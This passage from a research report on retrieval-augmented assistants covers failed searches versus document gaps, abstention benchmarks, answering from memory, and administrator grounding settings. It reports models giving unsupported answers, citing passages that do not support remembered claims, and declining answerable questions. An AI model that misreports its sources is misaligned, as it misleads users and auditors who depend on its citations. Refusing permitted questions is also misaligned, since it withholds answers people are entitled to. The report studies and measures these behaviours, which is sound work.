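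The objection is correct when the sources don't address whether a question is open, but sometimes a source states that it is. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), published on the day of Alpöge's announcement, reported that mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years and that a claimed proof was not yet an accepted one. An assistant with this article could have answered that, according to Yates, the hypothesis had no accepted proof on 20 November 2026. It could have supported this answer as it would any other statement taken from a document, without searching everything that people know.

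The answer has to include the date. Three days later, The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) reported a different status in its headline. An assistant that had only the first article and answered "nobody knows" without a date would have been wrong within the week. An assistant that had both articles should have used the later one, because a proof settles the question and an earlier report that no proof existed doesn't contradict it.

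The source must also come from someone in a position to know. A survey of a research field by one of its specialists is good evidence that a problem in the field was open when the survey appeared. The minutes of a staff meeting might state that "nobody knows" why the fire alarm went off on Tuesday, but this probably means that nobody in the room knew. The alarm company may have the explanation in its logs. Similarly, if a flood destroyed the 2019 training records at Dana's company, there may be no document that shows whether Dana took the course that year, but Dana may remember.

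A question about the future may have an answer in a published document, even though its wording shows that the event hasn't happened yet. In April 2006, a manager could have asked when the new fire-safety duties would begin, and the amendment to the Order had already set the date as 1 October. Before an assistant answers that nobody knows whether the regulation will change in the next ten years, it should look for amendments that ministers have made but not yet brought into force. If it finds none, it can say so and add that a change remains possible.

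## Telling a gap in the documents from a failed search

When an assistant using RAG searches a company's folder and finds nothing about the Riemann hypothesis, the model still can't know whether the folder covers it. The folder may contain 60,000 passages, and the model has read only the five that the search returned. It knows that the search did not return an answer, but the answer could be in any of the other 59,995.

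### Three failures with the same reply

Suppose the safety manager asks how long a fire-safety certificate stays valid, and the assistant replies that it found no information. Any of three failures could have caused that reply, and each needs a different fix.

| Failure | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the collection | No document states how long certificates last | Add a document that does, or ask whoever sets the rule |
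| Failed search | The training policy states it, but the search returned other passages | Reword the query, fetch more passages or rebuild the index |
| Overlooked passage | The model received the right page of the policy and did not use it | Send fewer passages, put the best ones first or use a better model |

A better search engine can't find a rule that nobody wrote down. If the search missed a passage that does exist, adding documents can make the problem worse, because more passages then compete for the same five places in the results.

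An evaluator can attribute a failure by working through the process in order:

1. Look for a passage anywhere in the collection that answers the question. If there is none, the failure is a gap.
2. If there is one, check whether any passage the model received answers the question. If none does, the search failed.
3. If one does, the model overlooked it. Give the model that passage alone. If it now answers, the other passages probably distracted it.

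The second step requires a log of exactly what the model received, because rerunning the search next month may return something else. The evaluator also has to accept any passage that answers the question. The same rule often appears in several company documents, so an evaluator who looks only for page 12 of the policy will record a failed search even if the model received the rule from the staff handbook.

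The first step is the hardest because failing to find a passage proves a gap only if someone has read the whole collection. An evaluator who checks for gaps with the assistant's own search engine will miss the same passages the assistant missed. Creating a gap deliberately is easier, by removing a document or asking about something that happened after the newest document was written.

### How often the answer is there after all

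Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions and its document collection contains answers to 700 of them. If the search finds 90% of those answers, it succeeds 630 times and fails 370 times. In 300 of the failures, the collection has no answer, and in the other 70, the search missed it. If the assistant responds to every failed search with "our documents don't cover this", 19% of those responses will be wrong. If the search finds 99% of the answers, it fails 307 times, and only 7 of those responses (2%) will be wrong.

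In general, let p be the share of questions that the collection can answer and r the search's recall, meaning the share of those answers that it finds:

share of failed searches whose answer is in the collection = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

The top of the fraction counts the answers that the search missed, and the bottom counts all the searches that failed. The result depends on the collection as much as on the search:

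| Share of questions the collection can answer | Recall 70% | Recall 90% | Recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 41% | 19% | 2% |
| 95% | 85% | 66% | 16% |

A failed search is weaker evidence of a gap when the collection is more complete. If a company fills most of the gaps in its documents but keeps the same search engine, its assistant will answer more questions, but a larger share of its reports that the documents lack something will be wrong.

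If the model also overlooks one in ten of the 630 answers it receives, the assistant gives 433 "not found" replies. Of these, 300 come from gaps in the documents (69%), 70 from failed searches (16%) and 63 from overlooked passages (15%).

The same arithmetic shows when to search again. If a second search found 90% of the 70 missed answers, it would recover 63, or about one for every six searches repeated. If the first search were the 99% one, the second would recover about six answers in 307 attempts. But a second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Searching again for "Dana Price" won't find a row under her former surname.

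A company doesn't need to know p and r separately. It can give 100 failed searches to someone who knows the documents and count how many answers that person finds. The count will be a little low, because the person will miss some answers too.

A model can't do any of this with an ordinary prompt, which contains neither number. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (2025) describes the closed-world assumption as assuming that "a proof would have been found if it were available". This makes it an assumption about the searcher as well as the source. The paper also cites the linguist Benoît de Cornulier, who holds that a person knows whether something is true only if they would know it if it were true, and they know this about themselves. An assistant with a 99% search nearly meets the first requirement, but it can't meet the second unless someone has measured the search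 and put the result in the prompt.

### From the collection to the world

The manager usually wants to know about Dana, not about the collection. A failed search is then evidence about whether something happened, and its strength depends on two chances. Let c be the chance that the collection records a true claim, and r the chance that the search finds the record if it exists. Let q be the probability that the claim is true before anyone searches. After a failed search:

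probability that the claim is true = q(1 − cr) / (1 − qcr)

Suppose q is 0.5 and r is 0.9. Of 1,000 such claims, 500 are true. If c is 0.9, the collection records 450 of the true claims and the search finds 405. That leaves 595 claims without a result, of which 95 (16%) are true. If c is 0.3, the collection records 150 of the true claims and the search finds 135. That leaves 865 claims without a result, of which 365 (42%) are true, so a failed search lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 50% to 42%.

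A perfect search would lower the 16% to 9%, but it would lower the 42% only to 41%, because 350 of the true claims are not in the collection. An assistant that keeps searching a thin collection can become much surer of what the collection contains without learning much about whether a claim is true. A no is justified only when c and r are both 1, because only then is the probability zero.

In the company whose register captures 95% of completed courses, answering "no" was wrong for 31% of the people without a row, assuming a perfect search. If the search finds only 90% of the rows, "no" is wrong for 57% of the people for whom it returns nothing.

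Philosophers discuss this inference under the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. His main example is the search for fossils of intermediate forms that would support common ancestry. An animal must first leave a fossil, and then someone must find it. A document search has the same difficulty, and its failure can be measured in the same way. If the claim is false, the search always comes up empty, and if it is true, the search comes up empty with probability 1 − cr. With c and r both at 0.9, an empty result is about five times as probable if the claim is false. With c at 0.3, it is only 1.4 times as probable. The slogan is literally wrong in both cases, but in the second the evidence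 is so weak that a manager could reasonably ignore it.

Logic textbooks usually treat such reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. A standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound, and that other arguments of the same form are legitimate. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give the example of a drug that has shown no toxic effects, which is good evidence that the drug is safe if the tests would have detected toxicity. They call the chance of detection the test's sensitivity. In a document search, this is the product cr.

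They also treat a source's completeness as a matter of degree. Suppose someone asks whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If everyone has replied to the invitation, Smith is coming. If nobody has replied, the answer is worthless. Between those extremes, the answer becomes more useful as more people reply.

The picnic also shows that a missing record can support "yes". Hahn and colleagues asked 72 students to rate such arguments from 0 to 10. When a library catalogue did not list a book as absent, students rated the conclusion that it was on the shelf at 6.2 on average. When the catalogue did not list the book as present, they rated the conclusion that it was absent at 4.0. Each average comes from 18 people, so the direction of the difference matters more than the exact numbers. What the safety manager can infer from a missing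 name depends on what the list records. Dana's absence from a list of completed courses suggests that she hasn't trained, but her absence from a list of people overdue for training suggests that she has.

### Where the calculation breaks

Both formulas rely on the assistant being able to recognise a failed search. But a model may accept a passage about Diana as evidence about Dana. If this happens for one false claim in five, the 16% in the earlier example rises to 19%, because fewer false claims end in an empty result. The larger problem is that the assistant now answers "yes" to 100 of the 500 false claims.

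The measured recall may also be too high. People often write test questions while looking at the passage that answers them, and they borrow its words. The manager asks about "the fire thing" instead and gets worse results. If recall is 99% on the test but 90% on real questions, the answer is in the documents for 19% of failed searches instead of 2%.

Average coverage can give a misleading probability when coverage varies within a source. Suppose half the claims concern Leeds, where the register records 90% of completed courses, and half concern Cardiff, where it records none. With q at 0.5 and r at 0.9, 37% of the claims without a result are true. But the figure is 16% for Leeds and 50% for Cardiff, so no employee has a 37% chance of having trained. The calculation should use the coverage of the part of the source that the question concerns.

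The prior q varies too. A manager who asks about Dana because a colleague remembers sitting next to Dana on the course should start with q well above 50%, and the same empty result should convince the manager less.

### Judging only the passages

Several benchmarks test what models do when the passages lack an answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask whether the passages contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so an evaluator can apply the test without knowing the truth. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passages sufficient.

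Gemini 1.5 Pro, given this definition and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The same cases show what models did with each kind of context:

| Model | Sufficient: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% |

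Claude's 11% are cases where it declined to answer although the text was sufficient, which this report counts as overlooked passages. Gemini rarely did this, but it gave more wrong answers when the text was sufficient. Some of the correct answers given when the text was insufficient probably came from model memory. There were 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient cases, so a single case changes a percentage by nearly two points. All three models date from 2024.

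Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less with RAG than without it. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52% and Gemini's from 100% to 19%. Part of this fall is intended, since the passages supply answers the models lacked. The table's last column is better evidence of a problem, because it covers cases where abstaining was appropriate.

The sufficiency test separates an overlooked passage from the other two failures, but it labels both a gap and a failed search "insufficient". On HotpotQA, a set of questions written from Wikipedia, the search returned five passages per question from a Wikipedia snapshot, and the automated rater judged only about 44% of the results sufficient. Most of the rest are probably failed searches, since Wikipedia should contain the answers, but the researchers did not check. They suggest using the rater to decide whether to search again. That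 would help with failed searches, but a system would still need a rule for when to stop searching.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) test whether models can identify why the text they are given doesn't support an answer. They started with questions that strong models answered correctly, then had language models alter the question or its passages in 176 ways. The changes fall into six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for opinion or prediction where the text has only facts. Each category includes changes of three strengths. A model should still answer after a mild change, but after a stronger one it should refuse and give the right reason.

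Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score for refusing with the right reason, 73.0%, on short texts from Natural Questions. On questions with several documents, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. GPT-4o failed to refuse in 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

Models often predicted the code "missing information" when the real problem was something else. On the Natural Questions version, it made up 25% of all predictions but was correct for at most one question in six. So the code is poor evidence that even the passages lack the information. If two passages give different validity periods for a certificate and the assistant reports missing information, the manager will look for a third document when she needs to find out which of the two is current.

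*RefusalBench* can't distinguish a gap in the collection from a failed search, because it supplies the passages and runs no search. When it removes a chief executive's name from a Wikipedia passage, "missing" is the right label for that passage, but the name is still in Wikipedia. A complete RAG system should search again in this case, but the benchmark gives full marks to a model that stops after reporting the name as missing.

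### Creating the gap

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, avoid having to prove that a collection lacks an answer by removing the answer themselves. Their software, KnowOrNot, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each.
2. Filters discard questions that are too similar to others, so that each answer should depend on one fact.
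3. The software removes one question-and-answer pair from the collection and asks a model that question.
4. A second model judges whether the reply abstains.

The test used GPT-4o and 331 questions about Singapore's immigration services, pensions, health insurance and driving rules. The answer was never available to the model, so abstaining was always correct.

| Instructions to the model | No documents | Whole remaining collection | Five closest entries |
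|---|---|---|---|
| Cite sources and state when none is relevant | 1.8% | 26.6% | 40.2% |
| Use only the documents, otherwise abstain | Not tested | 49.2% | 60.7% |

Even under the strict instructions, GPT-4o used the five closest entries to answer 39% of the questions. Two-thirds of those answers were mostly incorrect, so it gave bad answers about government policy to about a quarter of all the questions.

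The middle column is the most surprising. Putting the whole remaining collection in the prompt rules out a failed search, because the model can check every entry and establish that the answer isn't there. Yet in this test, a model with the whole collection abstained less often than a model with five entries. A likely reason is that a longer text contains more entries that resemble an answer.

KnowOrNot can establish that removing a fact leaves a gap, provided its filters work, though an answer that follows from two other entries together could survive the removal. Its main experiment has no failed searches, because the answer is always missing. Testing each question twice, once with the fact removed and once with it restored, would supply them. If the search missed the restored fact for ten questions in 100, the evaluator would have ten known failed searches to compare with 100 known gaps.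 In those ten cases, the model might receive the same five entries both times, and then only information about the search itself could help it distinguish the failed search from the gap.

UAEval4RAG, the evaluation framework by Peng and colleagues, creates unanswerable requests for any document collection. Only one of its six categories, "out-of-database", is a gap in the collection. The last two columns show how often a system's response met the researchers' criteria when the collection was a set of Wikipedia pages for the trivia dataset TriviaQA.

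| Category | Example or description | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?", with no place given | 17% | 30% |
| False presupposition | The opening date of a Disney resort in Georgia | 81% | 94% |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | 46% | 79% |
| Modality-limited | A request for a photo from a text-only system | 32% | 88% |
| Safety-concerned | A request whose answer could cause harm | 58% | 76% |
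| Out-of-database | A relevant question that the collection can't answer | 81% | 95% |

To create out-of-database questions, the software takes key phrases from the collection, finds recent news articles about them, and has a language model write questions from the articles. It then searches the collection for each question and keeps the questions that no retrieved passage answers. The label "out-of-database" therefore depends on a failed search, but it is probably still reliable because old collections rarely contain new facts. If 5% of the candidate questions had answers in the collection and the check found 90% of them, about 0.5% of the final labels would be wrong. With ordinary user questions, of which the collection might answer 70%, the same check would get about 19% of the labels wrong.

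UAEval4RAG runs a real search and includes answerable questions, so it comes closer than the other benchmarks to covering both failures. But when a system declines an answerable question, the reported scores don't show whether the search missed the passage or the model overlooked it. A system that finds less can also appear better at recognising unanswerable requests, because it has less to answer from. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, one configuration answered 52.2% of the answerable questions correctly and responded acceptably to 55.7% of the unanswerable requests. Another, which used GPT-4o to rerank the passages, scored 35.0% and 65.2%.

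The prompt has a similar effect. On TriviaQA, one set of instructions raised acceptable responses from 53% to 84% without reducing correct answers. On MuSiQue, the most restrictive instructions raised acceptable responses from 62% to 88%, but correct answers fell from 49% to 16%.

### Searching when no answer exists

An assistant that can search repeatedly has to decide when to stop. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,188 questions, half of them answerable, to study that decision. The unanswerable half includes questions about future events ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), questions with false premises ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and questions that leave out essential information.

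Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Xie and colleagues report that it also reduced correct abstention by 12.8% in relative terms. Most of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell only slightly on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

The extra work of searching is easier to see. The researchers calculate a token score by counting the tokens (pieces of text) that a model writes, adding a quarter of the tokens it reads and 500 for each search, and dividing the total by the number of correct responses. With OpenAI's o4-mini, answer accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, but the token score kept rising up to the limit of 19, while abstention got worse. When the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages that excluded it, the average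 token score rose to 3.6 times its previous level, but answer accuracy hardly changed, at 70.1% against 71.4%. The models answered more than half of the questions without any search, so accuracy is a poor measure of what either collection contained.

The content of the results mattered much more than the number of searches. Some retrieved documents indicate that a question has no answer, for example by stating that a matter is uncertain. When all the retrieved documents did this, six models abstained on 89% to 99% of the unanswerable questions. When all the documents appeared to support an answer, the models abstained on only 16% to 20%. But people write down what they know far more often than what they don't, so documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results.

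Adding ten such documents per question to the collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points, partly, the researchers suggest, because the search ranked them too low. Including examples of when to abstain in the prompt worked better. It raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered answer accuracy by 1.8 points. A company could still try adding documents on a small scale, starting with a page that states what the training register leaves out, provided it checks that the search returns the page when someone asks about Cardiff.

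The over-searching study doesn't separate a gap from a failed search either. Its unanswerable questions have no correct answer in any collection, which isolates the decision to stop but leaves out questions whose existing answers the search missed. For those, another search may be what the manager needs. In the invented collection of 700 answers, an assistant that always stopped after one attempt would miss 70 of them.

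## Answers the model remembers but the sources do not contain

When a search finds nothing, the assistant may still be able to answer from model memory. For example, the safety manager's company files don't give the year of the fire regulation, but the assistant could reply "2005" from memory. Whether it should do so depends on its instructions and on how often such answers are wrong.

### Four combinations of source and memory

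An answer can be in the source, in the model's memory, in both or in neither. *ERA* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method built on these four cases. For each case, the method pairs a response the model should prefer with responses it should avoid.

| In the passages? | In memory? | Example | Preferred response | Responses to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The year of the Order, with a copy in the files | The correct answer | "I don't know" |
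| No | Yes | The year of the Order, with no copy in the files | The correct answer, from memory | "I don't know", or a wrong answer drawn from the passages |
| Yes | No | Whether Omar attended on 4 May | The correct answer, from the passages | A wrong answer, or "I don't know" |
| No | No | Whether Dana trained in 2019, with the records lost | "I don't know" | Any answer, even the correct one |

To test whether the model remembers an answer, the researchers ask it the question several times without documents. They count the answer as known if the share of correct replies exceeds a threshold. They then use GPT-4o to check whether the passages returned by the search contain or imply the answer. An answer therefore counts as missing from the source if the collection lacks it or if the search fails to find it.

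In the last row, the researchers reject even a true answer because they want to discourage lucky guesses. If a model guesses the right year once in ten attempts, rewarding that answer also encourages the guessing that produced the nine wrong ones.

ERA gives extra weight to training examples where memory and passages seem to disagree. Two added components estimate whether an answer has support, one from the question alone and the other from the question with its passages. Each divides its belief between "supported" (S), "unsupported" (U) and "uncertain":

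conflict = S₁ × U₂ + U₁ × S₂

If the first component assigns 0.7 to "supported" and 0.1 to "unsupported", and the second assigns 0.1 and 0.8, the conflict is 0.57 and the example gets extra weight in training. If the second component is mostly uncertain, the example gets little extra weight.

Shin and colleagues compared ERA with Divide-Then-Align, an earlier method that uses the same four groups. With ERA, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 61% of the questions that only its memory could answer, up from 38% with Divide-Then-Align. But it abstained on only 41% of the questions that neither its memory nor the sources could answer, down from 48%. On Llama 3.1 8B, abstention rose from 60% to 76%, while correct answers from memory stayed at about 50%.

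The second row of the table suits a general assistant. For an assistant restricted to company files, it would reward grounding violations. A grounding violation is any answer, true or false, that lacks support from the source specified in the assistant's instructions.

### Three policies

An organisation can restrict the assistant to its sources, let it answer from memory if it labels those answers, or let it answer from memory without a label. The right choice depends on what people ask and how they will use the answers.

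**Answering only from the source** lets the reader check every answer against a document, and lets the organisation see from unanswered questions what its documents may lack. This policy suits questions about the facts in a legal file, such as when a particular tenant signed a lease. No model could have learned that date in training, so any date it gave from memory would be invented. Lawyers also ask about the law itself, which models have read, but their memory of it can be unreliable. For example, a model may have learned the Fire Safety Order's original start date but not the amended one.

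The drawback is that the assistant withholds true and useful answers. A manager who gets nothing from it may ask a public chatbot instead and receive the same answer from memory without warning. The policy is also impossible to apply literally, because a model needs what it learned in training to understand the documents. To work out when a two-year certificate from May 2025 expires, for example, the assistant has to know how to add two years to a date. A workable rule is that the model may rely on memory for the meaning of words and ordinary arithmetic, but not for the fact the user asks for.

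An assistant can answer from memory and label the answer as general knowledge. If a product manual gives a pressure limit in bar without explaining the unit, a labeled explanation saves the reader a search. This policy is riskier when the reader asks which cleaning fluid is safe. The model may remember instructions for an earlier version of the product, and the label helps only if it is accurate and the reader acts on it.

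**An assistant can answer from memory without labeling the answer.** Someone who asks a general assistant for the capital of France hasn't named a source, and labeling every ordinary fact would soon become distracting. This policy is much harder to justify once the person uploads a report and asks about it, since they will reasonably assume the answer comes from the report.

### What administrators can switch on and off

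Several products let an administrator choose whether the assistant may answer from what the model remembers. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building company assistants, has a setting called "Use general knowledge" on one documentation page and "Allow ungrounded responses" on another. AWS's *Using global controls in Amazon Q Business* describes two separate switches in Amazon Q Business, an assistant for company data. Nectir, which makes teaching assistants, lets the owner set a "knowledge scope".

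| Product and setting | Effect of allowing memory | Effect of not allowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, general knowledge | The agent can use what the model learned in training, even for questions outside its domain | The agent should use only its configured sources |
| Amazon Q Business, fall back to model knowledge | The model answers when the connected data has no answer | The assistant uses only company data, which is the default |
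| Amazon Q Business, direct queries to the model | Users can turn the data sources off and question the model alone | Users don't see this option |
| Nectir, knowledge scope | The assistant can use general knowledge | The assistant uses only the uploaded files |

The two Amazon switches work independently. Even after an administrator turns off the fallback, users can still question the model alone if the second switch is on. AWS has turned the second switch on by default in new installations since October 2024. AWS's optional hallucination check covers only answers based on retrieved text, not answers from memory. Amazon Q Business closed to new customers on 31 July 2026, and AWS directs them to Amazon Quick. AWS says the standard chat agent in Quick comes with model knowledge and web search enabled.

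According to a Microsoft support article, a Copilot Studio agent with general knowledge enabled uses both its configured sources and the model's own knowledge, and falls back on the model when the sources have no answer. This can disable other safeguards. In one case Microsoft describes, an agent stopped using its "unknown intent" topic, the prepared response for questions it doesn't recognise, because it answered those questions from general knowledge instead. If a company uses that topic to pass difficult questions to a colleague, the colleague will no longer receive them.

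Turning the setting off doesn't guarantee that the model will stop using memory. Microsoft describes a customer whose agent still mixed learned knowledge into its answers, and acknowledges that the setting "may not be functioning as intended". Written instructions can fail too. In a discussion hosted by Microsoft (2025), an employee suggested telling a SharePoint agent not to use general knowledge, and a user who tried this replied that the agent still used it. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is.

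Copilot Studio can also mark an answer that comes from an "official source", but this feature doesn't yet work with generative orchestration, the mode in which the agent chooses its tools and sources. Because the general-knowledge setting requires that mode, an administrator who turns it on can't use the mark to help readers tell official answers from remembered ones.

### Eighteen missing answers

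Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, measured how often commercial products answer without support. They collected one web page for each of 1,000 short factual questions. For 18 questions, the page did not contain the answer. The researchers did not replace those pages, and kept the questions as "canaries", on which a grounded assistant should abstain.

They uploaded the same 1,000 pages to three products and asked every question three times, so each product had 54 chances to answer a canary. The last column below is calculated from the published totals.

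| Product | Model | Canaries answered | Correct answers among them | Other questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | About 10% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | About 2% |
| Google Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | Almost none |

Of the 74 answers, 45 were correct, but the study counts all 74 as grounding violations because it measures whether a product stays within its documents. Whether it recalls a correct answer or fabricates one, the product is answering without evidence. Doing so often produces correct answers about public facts, so a test that counts only correct answers rewards it. Gemini had the highest accuracy of the three products across all 1,000 questions, but OpenAI ranked first on a penalty-based score.

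The same behaviour would produce fabrications on private documents such as contracts and medical records, according to an untested prediction by do Rosario and colleagues. The closest evidence is Foo and colleagues' test on Singapore government policy, in which most of GPT-4o's unsupported answers were bad.

A low canary rate can also come from too much caution. CustomGPT.ai declined to answer about one in ten questions whose answers were in the collection, usually after its search returned no citations. OpenAI declined far fewer of them and did almost as well on the canaries, so CustomGPT.ai's extra caution seems to have helped it very little.

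The study used only 18 questions, and asking each one three times doesn't make 54 independent questions. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 29% for CustomGPT.ai. If the result is counted as three questions out of 18, the interval is about 6% to 39%. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI differ by one question, so the study doesn't show which is better. The gap between Gemini and the other two is too large for the small sample to explain.

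The prompts also differed, because OpenAI's and Google's products received an instruction to use the documents and wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept an instruction with each request, so it never received that wording. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory (2026)* tested a model that stored a user's history in its weights, and reports that adding a clause about declining to the prompt raised abstention from 8.7% to 53.3% on questions about things absent from the history. The difference in prompts should therefore have favoured CustomGPT.ai's rivals in the canary study, which makes it more striking that Gemini answered nearly every canary.

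All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They disclose this, hid the products' names from the automated judges and released the logs. Their product didn't come first on their own penalty-based score, which is somewhat reassuring. But they chose the rivals' settings. Gemini ran on a Flash model with minimal reasoning because they had limited access to the Pro model, so the 98.1% is for that configuration and may not apply to Google's strongest one.

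It's also unclear how thoroughly they checked that the answers were missing. The paper says that no document in the collection supports an answer to any canary, but its account of the results mentions only the page collected for each question. One of the other 999 pages could contain the answer, though this probably didn't happen often with such specific questions.

### Retrieved text against memory

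*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, independent test that used 1,000 questions generated from recent Wikipedia articles, with the web pages those articles cite as the collection. The prompt encouraged eight models to reply "I don't know" when appropriate. When the search failed to return all the pages needed, the models still answered between 48% and 74% of the time. GPT-5 answered correctly in 55% of these cases, answered wrongly in 18% and declined the rest. Depending on the model, 48% to 75% of the answers given were correct, a range that includes the canary study's 61%.

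Not all of those answers came from memory. The models still scored 40% to 54% on ordinary questions that a model had got wrong without documents and for which the search had failed. Do and colleagues suggest that other pages contained the answer or gave enough of a hint. A fifth of all the questions also had a false premise, and the correct response to these was to point out the error. The figures therefore show that models often answer after a poor search, but not how many of those answers came purely from memory.

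IRB also shows how retrieved text can interfere with a correct memory. On ordinary questions that GPT-4.1 could answer without documents, it was correct 97% of the time when the search returned the right pages, but only 69% of the time when it returned the wrong ones. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, accuracy on such questions fell from 95% to 90%, and reasoning models generally kept more of their correct answers. The researchers count this as resilience, because IRB gives credit for a correct answer whatever its source. A company that allows only sourced answers would count some of the same responses as grounding violations. GPT-4.1's lower score may partly reflect replies of "I don't know", which that company would prefer.

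The wrong pages in IRB may omit the answer rather than contradict the model. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) created direct conflicts by changing a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and asking the question again. If the model gave the altered fact, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, which no longer appeared there, it had used memory.

Six open-weight models relied on memory for between 1.2% and 15.7% of such claims. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The largest Qwen model's rate was 8.5% when a date was moved by two to five years and 17.6% when it was moved by more than a century, perhaps because an absurd date is easier to reject. These models are small and date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to current commercial products.

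### Whether a label can be trusted

The remembered answers looked like sourced ones. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The cited passage could not support the claim because the researchers had removed the original date from every passage.

An automated checker that compares claims with passages did no better than chance at catching this. For one model, it rated the remembered claims as better supported, on average, than the others, even though the passages gave a different date. A citation is therefore a poor substitute for a label, and a company can't rely on this kind of checker to find false citations.

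In about a quarter of the records, the largest Qwen model gave both the date from the passage and the date it remembered, and added that the source seemed wrong. This is more useful because the reader has both dates and a reason to check. The other five models almost never did this.

A company could also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) examines how four models respond to that question. When asked for the capital of France, a model answered "Paris" both when the document mentioned Paris and when it gave an unrelated fact instead. The model then reported its source as "context" in the first case and "knowledge" in the second.

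The researchers tested whether the models produced this report by rereading the document. Removing or replacing the document after the models had answered never changed the report. The researchers then copied the stored internal state for the question and answer from one run into another with identical wording, and every report switched to match the run that had supplied the state. The models were therefore using some trace of how they had processed the question, which is a better basis for a label than a guess made afterwards.

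The labels may still be unreliable. Afendulev and colleagues used very simple facts and one-sentence documents, and kept only the runs in which the answer and the report matched expectations. They also couldn't tell whether the trace records which source the model used or only which sources were available. If a document and the model's memory both give "Paris", a report of "context" may mean only that the document contained the answer.

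Software can label answers from memory more reliably by requesting them separately. It first prompts the model to answer from the documents. If the model abstains, the software prompts it again without the documents and shows the second answer under its own heading. That heading is accurate because the model had no documents to use. The first answer may still contain something from memory, so the separation depends on the model abstaining when the documents don't contain the answer.

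### Is a true answer from memory harmless?

An assistant can sometimes safely give an answer that it remembers but its sources do not contain. If it tells the safety manager that the Order dates from 2005, the answer is correct, the year will not change, and she can confirm it in a minute, so refusing to tell her would protect nobody.

But an organisation has to choose a policy without being able to select only the true answers, and the canary study gives a rough idea of the results. Gemini gave 90 wrong answers, 20 of them on the 18 canaries, which made up less than 2% of the questions. On canaries, 38% of its answers were wrong, compared with 2.4% on the rest.

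Wrong answers become more common as the collection covers fewer of the questions. Suppose an assistant with those error rates answers 1,000 questions, and its collection covers 700 of them. It would give about 17 wrong answers to the 700 and 113 to the other 300. It would also answer about 187 of the 300 correctly, and an assistant restricted to its sources would withhold those answers. Accurate labels would let the reader pick out the 300 answers to check, instead of having to look for 130 errors among 1,000 answers that look alike.

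The 187 correct answers were possible because the questions were about public facts that the model had learned. Even on public facts, answers from memory can be much less accurate. When Do Rosario and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the full set of questions without any documents, only 34% of its answers were correct. On questions about Dana's training or a tenant's lease, the model would get almost no correct answers from memory and would still give wrong ones.

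A true answer can also cause harm if it comes with a false citation. Suppose the assistant gives the right year for the Order but cites the company's fire policy, which doesn't give the year. An auditor who checks the policy may then doubt the assistant's other citations. If nobody checks it, the manager may copy the false citation into a report.

Answering from memory can also hide a gap in the documents. If the assistant always supplies the year from memory, the company has no reason to add a copy of the Order to its files. The gap will matter when someone asks about a duty that a later amendment has changed, and the assistant answers from the version it learned in training.

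## Denying that something exists because the sources do not mention it

When neither the sources nor model memory contains an answer, an assistant may tell the user that what they asked about doesn't exist. Suppose the company introduced a refresher course called FS-02 last week, and the safety manager asks how long the course takes. The assistant's documents are a month old and list only FS-01. If it replies "There is no course called FS-02", it is making a claim about the company based only on a gap in its documents. This is a premise denial, an unsupported assertion that something named in the question does not exist. It is a less obvious kind of over-closure, because the manager's question took the course's existence for granted.

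### What a question takes for granted

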